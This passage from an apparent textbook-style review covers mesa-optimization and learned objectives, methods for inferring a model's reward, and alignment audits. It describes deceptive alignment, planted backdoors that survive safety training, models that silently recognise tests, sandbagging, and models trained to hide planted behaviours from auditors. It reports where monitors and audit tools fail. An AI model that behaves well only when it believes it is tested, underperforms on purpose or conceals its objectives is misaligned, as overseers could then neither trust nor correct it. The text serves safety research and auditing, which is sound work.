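Saying that a system has an objective can simply describe its behaviour. "It heads for the right-hand end" summarises the CoinRun agent's behaviour well, and the term "learned objective" requires no more than that. A stronger claim is that the system represents a goal internally, so that some pattern in its activity stands for a favoured outcome and influences its choices. The strongest claim is that the system searches, comparing possible plans and choosing the one that best achieves the goal.

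### Mesa-optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the most demanding sense of having an objective. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

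Training is an optimizer, since it searches through parameter values. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the specification it works from is the base objective. If it produces a network that runs a search of its own, that network is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its search has a mesa-objective:

θ* = argmax_θ E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax_π E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

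Training selects the parameters θ according to how well the policy π_θ scores on the base objective. Training affects the mesa-objective only through that policy, so any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in training receives the same score.

Designers then have two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what they intend. CoastRunners was a failure of outer alignment. Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. CoinRun looks like a failure of inner alignment, but Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, because an agent can misgeneralize without searching for anything.

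Hubinger and colleagues describe several ways in which a mesa-optimizer can do well in training with the wrong objective:

- **Proxy alignment.** A cleaning robot that wants dust in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors in training, but might later vacuum the soil out of a potted plant.
- **Approximate alignment.** The network cannot represent the base objective exactly and learns something close to it.
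- **Suboptimality alignment.** A robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist cleans well because it wrongly believes that vacuuming destroys dirt. It would stop once it learned the truth.

Proxies also save computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes much longer than disliking pain.

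### Deceptive alignment

Suppose a mesa-optimizer wants to reach corner B of a small grid, while training rewards corner A. It will run five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal with A, so it reaches B once in total. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three runs. An agent that knows all this does best by behaving well until training ends. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

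- The agent's objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters. If it cared only about the current run, it would go to B immediately.
- The agent knows that training is selecting it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- The agent expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

Once such an agent behaves perfectly in training, its real objective hardly affects its actions, so training creates little pressure to change that objective. Ngo and colleagues add that high scores make people more likely to trust the system and deploy copies of it.

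These conditions describe when deception would benefit an agent, but not how often training produces an agent that meets them. Hubinger and colleagues were unsure when training would favour objectives that extend so far. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on language models that researchers had trained to misbehave when the date indicated deployment. In the largest models, the behaviour often survived safety training. Because the researchers had trained the behaviour deliberately, the experiment is evidence that deception can persist but provides little evidence about whether it would arise by itself.

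### Goals without an explicit search

Ngo and colleagues use a broader definition, under which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the policy favours. The policy needs no separate scoring function, because a single network could represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activity. A policy could also have several goals. For example, it might have learned both to be honest and to make money. If its concept of honesty differed slightly from ours, it might find profitable strategies that were honest by its concept but not by ours.

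If an agent plans towards the wrong outcome, improving its predictions makes it better at reaching that outcome. Ngo and colleagues left open to what extent existing networks had goals that they planned towards, but expected such goals to become more common because planning makes efficient use of limited data.

### The case for habits

Many trained policies may have no goal in either of the internal senses. Reinforcement learning strengthens rewarded actions without storing the reward, so its most direct product is a set of habits, each with its own trigger, such as braking for lights ahead, steering towards the middle of the lane and slowing down near a school. On familiar roads, a car with these habits could get passengers home as reliably as one that plans. Hubinger and colleagues think most organisms, including plants, similarly follow heuristics that evolution selected, without trying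 to achieve anything.

If a trained system is only a collection of habits triggered by cues, talk of goals may add nothing. Any behaviour, even a bottle cap's, fits some reward function, so finding one that fits is little evidence of a goal. To predict what a system will do somewhere new, an engineer needs to know which cues trigger which habits, and naming a goal afterwards predicts nothing more. Naming one can even mislead, because a single goal may not describe the whole system. The two networks in the CoinRun agent, for example, had learned different proxies. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisoned fish recipes gave bad answers about a fishing trip but not about a road trip. A list of the contexts that trigger bad answers predicts this better than a malicious purpose does.

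Describing a system by its goal can be much shorter than listing its habits, and can lead to different predictions. When a road closes, a car that plans towards a destination finds another way, while a car with habits tied to the usual route may get stuck. Researchers can test for that difference. The distinction between goals and habits may also be less sharp than it seems, since Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective.

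### Measures of goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues used a test that compares two explanations of a path through a grid. One treats the policy as an agent heading for some square, and the other as a "device", a rule with no goal:

p_agent(path) = Σ_R p(path | R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = Σ_d p(path | d) × prior(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits the path better.

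| Policy after the start or goal moves | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Has memorized one route and otherwise moves at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The test distinguishes a system that pursues the wrong goal from one that has lost an ability. However, the researchers generated these paths to check their definition, and the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

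MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure a degree instead of choosing between two categories. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. For a single decision among n actions, their measure is:

MEG = max over β of E[ log π_β(a | o) ] − log(1/n)

Here π_β is a softmax policy for the suspected goal, and β sets how reliably it pursues that goal. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting π_β also assigns 80% probability to moving towards the cheese, so its average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese and one that always ran away from it would both score 0.69,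 because the cheese's location predicts their moves equally well.

In a small grid with a cliff, goal-directedness scores fell as MacDermott and colleagues made the agent's actions more random. The scores also fell when a larger target made the task easier, because reaching a large target is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming at it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) proposes a related ratio that compares how likely a policy is under a more goal-directed method of sampling policies with how likely it is under a less goal-directed one.

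The result depends heavily on which variables the analyst considers. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of producing its own actions, so measuring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. A system can also score low because the analyst didn't measure what it was pursuing. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a single difference in their first moves leads them into different parts of the environment.

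### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Finding evidence of an internal plan requires examining a network's internals. The most detailed evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. These networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, without being given a planning algorithm.

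In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained probes, which are simple models that read information from a network's activity. A probe could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. They distinguished having a plan from searching, which requires generating several plans and picking the one with the best predicted outcome. They found no representation of a plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

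A probe may read information that the network never uses. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to represent the long one. Changing the last layer's activity made the agent take the longer walk in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the longer way in 80.6%. Changes of similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The agent also refined its plan when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting. The evidence that it evaluated plans was weaker, consisting mostly of examples in which it dropped an appealing route that turned out to be blocked.

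Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. Parts of the network's memory, which they call path channels, each represent movement in a particular direction. The network extends paths forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Obstacles produce negative activity that spreads back along a path and erases it, and when two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

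Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They also found a harmless difference between the network's objective and its reward. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, but the network's activity along a path does not reflect the path's length. The network usually chooses shorter paths only because they connect to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

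The network compares fragments of competing plans, which fits even the 2024 definition of search. It is more debatable whether the strength of a path's activity counts as an explicitly represented objective. Either way, the result shows that model-free training can produce more than fixed reactions. It does not show that the CoinRun agent or a language model plans this way, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

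### Whether language models have coherent preferences

Brown and Young's maze agents had fairly consistent preferences, and researchers have looked for the same consistency in language models. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

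P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability. A model that prefers x to y, y to z and z to x has a preference cycle, so no ranking can fit its choices. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' choices produced one in less than 1%. Their rankings included preferences that nobody had intended. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

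Probes could predict these utilities from the models' internal activity. The largest models' answers to open-ended questions matched their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues infer that the models have value systems that increasingly guide their decisions.

Most of these choices had no consequences for the model, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Nearly all preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they produced when free to write anything. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for leisure, but a habit of choosing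 familiar material would produce the same choices.

How coherent a model's preferences appear also depends partly on the analysis. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the conditions for stable preferences as restrictions to test, because a model's architecture does not guarantee them. One condition is that changing an option's label should not change how often a model picks it. Several models in the study by Wang and colleagues strongly favoured an option because of its position, and the researchers removed this effect before calculating the models' scores. The corrected ranking can therefore be orderly even when an individual choice depends on which option came first. Wang and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence.

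Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether preferred outcomes motivate models. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who could not see the outcome compared the entries.

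| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

An appeal for effort reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, but a preferred outcome did so in none. So the models could do better, and the judges could detect the improvement. The results with harmful outcomes also show that the models did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund.

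This is strong evidence against treating a ranking as a general motive, but models could still have preferences that guide their choices without affecting their effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which preferences did match models' donation advice and refusals. A model might also doubt that an imaginary sponsor would pay. So far, the rankings predict similar choices well, as would a set of consistent habits.

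### Which checks depend on an internal objective

Showing a driverless car a red light at an empty junction is a useful test even if the car has only a reflex and no goal. Tests in new situations, fitted preference rankings, measures of goal-directedness and Højmark and colleagues' contrastive method all work without an internal objective. However, they work only if the system's behaviour is regular enough that results from the tested situations apply to others.

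Researchers can read or edit a goal inside a network only if the network represents one. Similarly, Bush and colleagues could redirect the Sokoban agent only because it stored a plan. A system can be unsafe even if no goal is found in it, because a self-driving car can crash by acting on learned responses to its inputs without representing a goal.

Deceptive alignment is harder to check from behaviour, because a deceptive system and a well-aligned one can act identically as long as the deceptive one classifies its situation as training. Examining the system's internals could distinguish them if the hidden objective is in a form people can read. A system made only of habits has no objective to protect, but it could still have a habit that only deployment triggers, and ordinary training would not reveal that either.

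## Inferring a system's objective from its behaviour

A tester who cannot look inside a system can still choose its inputs and record what it does. The most direct way to check its objective is to create a situation where the intended objective and a likely proxy would lead to different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin.

### Tests that separate a goal from its proxies

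The tester starts by listing whatever usually accompanied success in training, because any of it could have become a proxy. The next step is to work out what a system pursuing each candidate would do in various situations. For the driverless car, the list might include brake lights ahead and the junctions marked on its map:

| Situation | Stops for red lights | Stops for brake lights | Stops at mapped junctions |
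|---|---|---|---|
| Red light at a busy junction | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Red light at an empty junction | Stops | Drives on | Stops |
| Temporary red light at empty roadworks | Stops | Drives on | Drives on |

Only the roadworks test distinguishes the intended rule from both proxies. If the car drives on there, its behaviour at the empty junction indicates which proxy it learned. A car that stops for anything unfamiliar would also pass the roadworks test, so the tester needs a matching case with a green light. The tester also has to check that the car can detect the temporary lamp, since the car could fail because it didn't detect it.

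The table covers only the proxies in its columns. A car that stops for any red object above the road would pass every test in it. Testers can have a program search for revealing situations, or use investigator agents that choose their own questions, but they still need a way to recognise a wrong action.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) showed that narrow test data can hide large differences between reward functions. They built a reward function for a maze that matched the true reward except near one distant spot, where the reward was higher than at the real goal. The two functions looked almost identical on data from an expert who went straight to the goal, but very different on a mixture of expert and random movement, which reached more of the maze. An agent trained on the altered reward scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained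 on the true reward.

### Fitting a reward to a model's answers

Inverse reinforcement learning can begin without a list of suspected proxies. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied it to language models trained with RLHF. They fitted a reward function to answers sampled from each model before and after that training, without using the original reward model or any training records.

They assumed that RLHF had found the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes a response more common in proportion to exp(R/β). Responses that became more common must then have had a high reward. The fitting has three steps:

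1. For each prompt, the researchers mix one answer from the trained model with four from the earlier model.
2. A separate network gives each answer a score R.
3. Training adjusts this network so that its scores pick out the trained model's answer.

The third step uses this probability:

P(answer i came from the trained model) = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j)

If all five scores are equal, each answer has a probability of 20%. If the trained model's answer scores 2 and the others score 0, its probability rises to 65%.

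The formula can be used without knowing how likely either model was to write each answer. If answer i came from the trained model, the probability of the whole set is the earlier model's probability for all five answers, times exp(R_i), divided by a constant for that prompt. (The score R_i absorbs β.) Only exp(R_i) depends on which answer came from the trained model, so the other factors cancel. As with an RLHF reward model, the scores can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt.

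To see what the network rewarded, Beigi and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to it, which let them write each score as a sum of contributions from separate features. They flagged features whose contributions were unusually high in answers known to exploit the original reward. For a model that had learned to write overlong answers, these included repeating a point and adding needless caveats. In an overcautious model, further training with a penalty on the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, which suggests that the features mattered. But the diagnosis requires about 100 to 500 examples of the exploit, so someone must already know what the exploit looks like.

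### Expressing uncertainty about the reward

A single fitted reward does not show how many others would have fitted equally well. Beigi and colleagues reported ranges across three random starts, which measure how stable the fitting is but can miss other explanations. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, instead estimated a probability distribution over reward functions. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They tried to recover that reward from pairs of continuations, one written before training and one after.

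The method turns each continuation o into a list of numbers φ(o), averaged from the language model's internal states, so this step needs more than inputs and outputs. The reward is a weighted sum, R(o) = θ · φ(o). Each weight in θ starts with a normal distribution centred on zero, and the pairs update these distributions through the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = σ( α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)] )

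Here o⁺ comes from the trained model, o⁻ comes from the earlier one, and α is a fixed scale. Bou and colleagues divided the pairs into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next.

The recovered reward gave the trained model's continuation the higher score in 75.2% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77.3% for one with 8 billion. Five rounds gave a much narrower distribution than a single round, but about the same accuracy (75.2% and 76.0%). Bou and colleagues interpret the narrowing as reduced ambiguity.

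The narrowing may overstate how precisely the data determine the weights, because the method gives each weight an independent distribution. Suppose the trained model's answers are always politer and shorter by equal amounts. The data then determine the sum of the weights on politeness and brevity, but not either weight alone. If each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the data measure the sum to within 0.1, the correct standard deviation for each weight is still about 0.7, but the best approximation with independent distributions would put it at 0.1.

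An auditor can still use the uncertainty to spot unusual inputs. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and ranked the continuations by how uncertain their rewards were. A continuation from a prompt with the keywords ranked above one from a prompt without them 86–88% of the time. Ranking by the toxicity classifier's score did little better than chance.

### Training a new model on the recovered reward

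Both teams then trained the earlier model on the recovered reward and compared the result with the model they were auditing. The model trained on the Alignment Auditor's first-round reward avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments such as "Edit. And", which scored well. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the original classifier had, without leading the model to write such fragments.

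Gleave and colleagues had found a similar failure in their maze. One method trained an imitating agent and a reward function together. The imitator scored −5.4, almost as well as an agent trained on the true reward, but an agent trained from scratch on the fitted reward scored −27.3. The fitted reward was apparently reasonable along the imitator's route and misleading elsewhere.

Beigi and colleagues tested *IR³* mainly on Llama-2-7B, with further tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the model with five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. GPT-4 then compared the retrained models' answers with those of the audited model:

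| Model | Score by the known reward | Win rate against the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| Retrained on the recovered reward | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| Trained with DPO on the two models' answers | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Audited model | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining with the recovered reward reproduced 94% of the gain in reward. The match was less close by KL divergence, which was 0.024 from the audited model, compared with 0.046 before training. DPO copied the behaviour slightly better without producing a separate reward function. A close copy therefore shows that the recovered reward is sufficient to reproduce the behaviour on similar prompts, but another reward might also reproduce it. Beigi and colleagues could also compare their result with the known reward, but someone auditing a commercial model usually could not.

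### The distance between two reward functions

When the true reward is available, researchers can compare it with the recovered one directly, without training another model. Rescaling and potential shaping change a reward's numbers without changing the best policy, so Gleave and colleagues' measure, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), removes their effects before comparing the two rewards.

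Suppose a taxi moves between a depot and a taxi rank, and at each step it can stay or drive to the other place. The waiting reward pays 1 for every step that ends at the rank. The shaped copy adds potential shaping, with a potential of 5 at the rank and γ = 0.9. The arrival reward pays 1 only for driving from the depot to the rank, so a taxi that maximised it would shuttle back and forth. When rewards depend only on the two places, EPIC removes shaping with this formula:

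C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Here m(s) is the average reward for moves that start at s, and M is the average over all moves.

| Move | Waiting | Shaped copy | Arrival | Waiting and copy, shaping removed | Arrival, shaping removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot to depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Depot to rank | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Rank to depot | 0 | −5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
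| Rank to rank | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

In the shaped copy, for example, the average reward is 2.75 for moves from the depot, −2.25 for moves from the rank, and 0.25 for all moves. The value for driving from the rank to the depot becomes −5 + 0.9 × 2.75 + 2.25 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.5, which is the same as for the waiting reward.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between two adjusted columns and converts it to a distance:

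distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The waiting reward and its shaped copy have a correlation of 1 and a distance of 0. Without the adjustment, their correlation would be 0.74 and their distance 0.36, although the same actions are best under both. The waiting and arrival rewards have a correlation of 0.10 and a distance of 0.67. Exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

The result depends on which moves the analyst includes, which is why the comparison on expert data did not detect the altered maze reward. Another difficulty, according to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), is that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on moves outside their training data, where their values can be inaccurate.

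Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed measures that take account of how the environment works. STARC measures also ignore differences in how a reward function divides an action's average reward among its possible next states. Two reward functions have a distance of zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order. Suppose training on a recovered reward moves a system from one policy to another that the recovered reward rates at least as highly. The possible harm then has a limit:

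loss of true reward ≤ U × (best true reward − worst true reward) × distance

The best and worst are taken over all policies, and U is a constant that depends on the environment and the chosen measure. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound, so a large distance means that some such change of policy would cause a correspondingly large loss. EPIC guarantees neither bound in this form. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC measure correlated with the actual loss at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

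STARC distance depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so a distance of zero may not stay zero when those probabilities change. For example, the flat and lopsided rewards that agreed at even odds would have a distance of zero at those odds but a positive distance at odds of nine to one. Analysts therefore need to calculate the distance for the environment where the system will work. They may also have to estimate it from samples. In a simulated robot arm, the estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards whose true distance was 0, although the estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

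These distances can reveal errors that ordinary accuracy scores miss. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) recovered rewards from language models with 135 million to 410 million parameters, giving extra weight to pairs that were difficult for the fitted reward. For the largest model, the recovered reward that classified texts best was further from the true reward than the one produced by a standard method (0.82 versus 0.71 on a simplified STARC measure).

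### Certifying values with a few questions

A tester who only wants to know whether an agent's values are acceptable may not need to recover its reward function. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) looked for a short "driver's test" that could certify any agent of a given kind. They count an agent as aligned in an environment if every policy that is best under its own reward function is also best under the human's.

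Suppose a car loses p points for each minute of travel and q points for each near miss. At one junction, people would accept a 5-minute detour to avoid a near miss, so an aligned car must have q > 5p. At another, they would not accept a 20-minute detour, so it must have q < 20p. Other junctions might require q > 2p or q < 50p, but any car that meets the first two conditions also meets these. A tester can therefore verify the car's choices at all the junctions by checking which trip it prefers at the first two, without learning p or q.

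Brown and colleagues proved that such tests exist when the tester can ask for the agent's reward weights, its rewards in particular states, its estimates of future reward, or its preferences between sequences of actions. Asking only which action the agent would take cannot certify exact alignment, because an agent with p = q = 0 has no preference between the routes and could choose correctly throughout the test and differently afterwards. They also found that, under some conditions, a tester who designs two environments and observes the agent's policy in them can verify its alignment in an infinite family of others.

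The proofs require that the agent always take the best action by its own reward, and that this reward be a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The agent's answers must also reflect its actual reward. A planning system with a readable scoring formula might meet these conditions. Language models are much less suitable, because the order of the options can change their choices and a model could give the expected answers in order to pass.

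### The same behaviour, explained by many rewards

A critic could object that fitting a reward to behaviour cannot overcome non-identifiability. *IR³* relies on the same relation between reward and policy as DPO, so the reward it recovers is in effect β times the logarithm of how many times more likely training made each answer, plus a constant for the prompt. Almost any change in behaviour has a reward of this form, whatever caused it. If training taught a model to choose option A, the method would recover a reward for choosing option A, whether the model had a goal or only a habit. The method also misses any behaviour that training left unchanged. If the model flattered users equally often before and after training, the logarithm is zero, so a tendency to flatter that arose in pre-training does not appear in the recovered reward.

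Beigi and colleagues accept that they may not recover the original reward and seek only one that explains how RLHF changed the model. This is a reasonable aim for an auditor who wants to understand that change. It is less useful for predicting what the model will do in unfamiliar situations, where rewards that fit the same answers can imply different behaviour. More varied prompts would narrow the set of possible rewards, provided the model behaves normally when it answers them.

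### Models that recognise a test

All these methods can give wrong results if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests. If it misbehaves in 10% of the cases it considers real and never in those it considers tests, testers will see misbehaviour 1% of the time and users will see it 9.5% of the time. Collecting more test answers would make the testers more confident in the 1% estimate, even though it understates the rate users see.

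Models recognise many tests, but their written reasoning does not reliably show when they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

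Donnelly and colleagues studied silent recognition using a model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on it. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents about a fictional family of models that add § to an answer whenever they believe someone is testing them. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The model then added § to 99.7% of its answers on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test, although its reasoning mentioned test questions in only 17% of a sample.

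How often the symbol appeared depended strongly on what the model was told. On a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5% of answers by default and 94.3% when the instructions described the session as an evaluation. When the instructions said the session was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested. On two sets of agent tasks, however, the symbol remained rare even when the instructions announced an evaluation, so its absence there does not show that the model classified the tasks as real. Three kinds of method that use the model's internal activity to detect whether it recognises an evaluation failed to predict the symbol reliably.

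Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models that had learned how evaluations are designed scored as safer, even without mentioning a test. They also cite a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who edited the reasoning of open models to add or remove statements about being tested and found at most small effects on their answers. The second result covers only written statements, and a model could still act on recognition that it never writes down.

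Højmark and colleagues' contrastive method lessens the problem by comparing two copies of a model on the same tasks. Tests that separate goals from proxies are more vulnerable to it because they depend on unusual situations, which can look staged. Recorded requests from real users look more natural, but a goal and its proxy usually lead to the same answer on them. Donnelly and colleagues' model still added its test symbol to 14.8% of its answers to such requests.

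## Auditing models for hidden objectives

In an alignment audit, auditors get a model, some tools and a limited amount of time, and have to find out whether the model pursues anything its developers did not intend. Unlike a test that separates a goal from a suspected proxy, an audit begins without a guess about what went wrong. To measure how well audits work, researchers use model organisms, which are models in which they have deliberately planted a flaw.

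### The first auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. They trained a language model on artificial documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a recipe a higher score if it contains chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors and to avoid admitting it. The finished model also exploited errors that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models rather than a separate habit for each error.

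Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. The three that could examine its parameters and training data all worked out its objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own answer. A model that has learned to hide information when writing as the assistant may still reveal it when writing as the user.

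The game suggests that access to the parameters and training data matters, but only one team lacked it, so it is unclear which of the two helped more. The training data were also unusually informative because they included documents about the errors the model exploited. When a model picks up an objective by accident, its training data may contain no such documents.

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Later in 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced them with AI agents, which could investigate the same model repeatedly. Jordan Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a different game in which one team trained models to sandbag (deliberately perform below their ability) and another team tried to identify them. None of the ten detection methods reliably identified the sandbagging models.

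### AuditBench

Researchers who test an auditing tool on only one flawed model cannot tell whether it works in general or only on that model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give nothing but praise to users who work at Anthropic.

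The researchers trained each behaviour into the models in one of two ways. They used either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 artificial documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so a second round of training taught them not to. Supervised fine-tuning used only answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalized answers that did and made them rarer. Combining the two ways of training the behaviour with the two ways of training against disclosure gives four versions of each behaviour.

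An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target model. It could always set the target's instructions, send it messages and continue a conversation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judging model graded any of the ten as correct, so the percentages below are higher than they would be for a single guess. Each set-up had 896 runs, 16 on every model.

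| What the agent had besides conversation | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

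In text completion, the target continues raw text without any conversation format. In prefilling, the agent supplies the first words of the target's answer. The helper is a second model that writes many varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results. Without a helper, none of the three techniques worked better than plain conversation.

The best tool led mainly because it did well on the models trained on documents, where it found 86.6% of behaviours after supervised fine-tuning against confession and 82.6% after KTO. All four versions have the same number of models, so the tool's average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. A model that has learned about its own behaviour from documents may well write another such document when it continues raw text. The tool therefore suits flaws planted by training on documents, and its overall average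 of 58.0% is not an estimate of the chance of finding a flaw that arose in some other way.

Five of the tools read or changed the target's internal activity. They were sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, the activation oracle and the logit lens. The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The logit lens converts activity partway through a network into the tokens the network would favour if it stopped there. On models trained on documents and then fine-tuned against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points on the document-trained models and 3.8 points on the conversation-trained ones. In the hardest group, trained on conversations and then with KTO,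 no tool of any kind beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

These averages include some clear successes. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user asked about specific laws. Through conversation alone, the agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs. With sparse autoencoders, it found features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 8 runs this way, and in 14 with activation oracles.

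No internal tool helped with the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. But when the target wrote users' messages, the users in them said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated staff from different companies and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Why a tool that works alone may not help an agent

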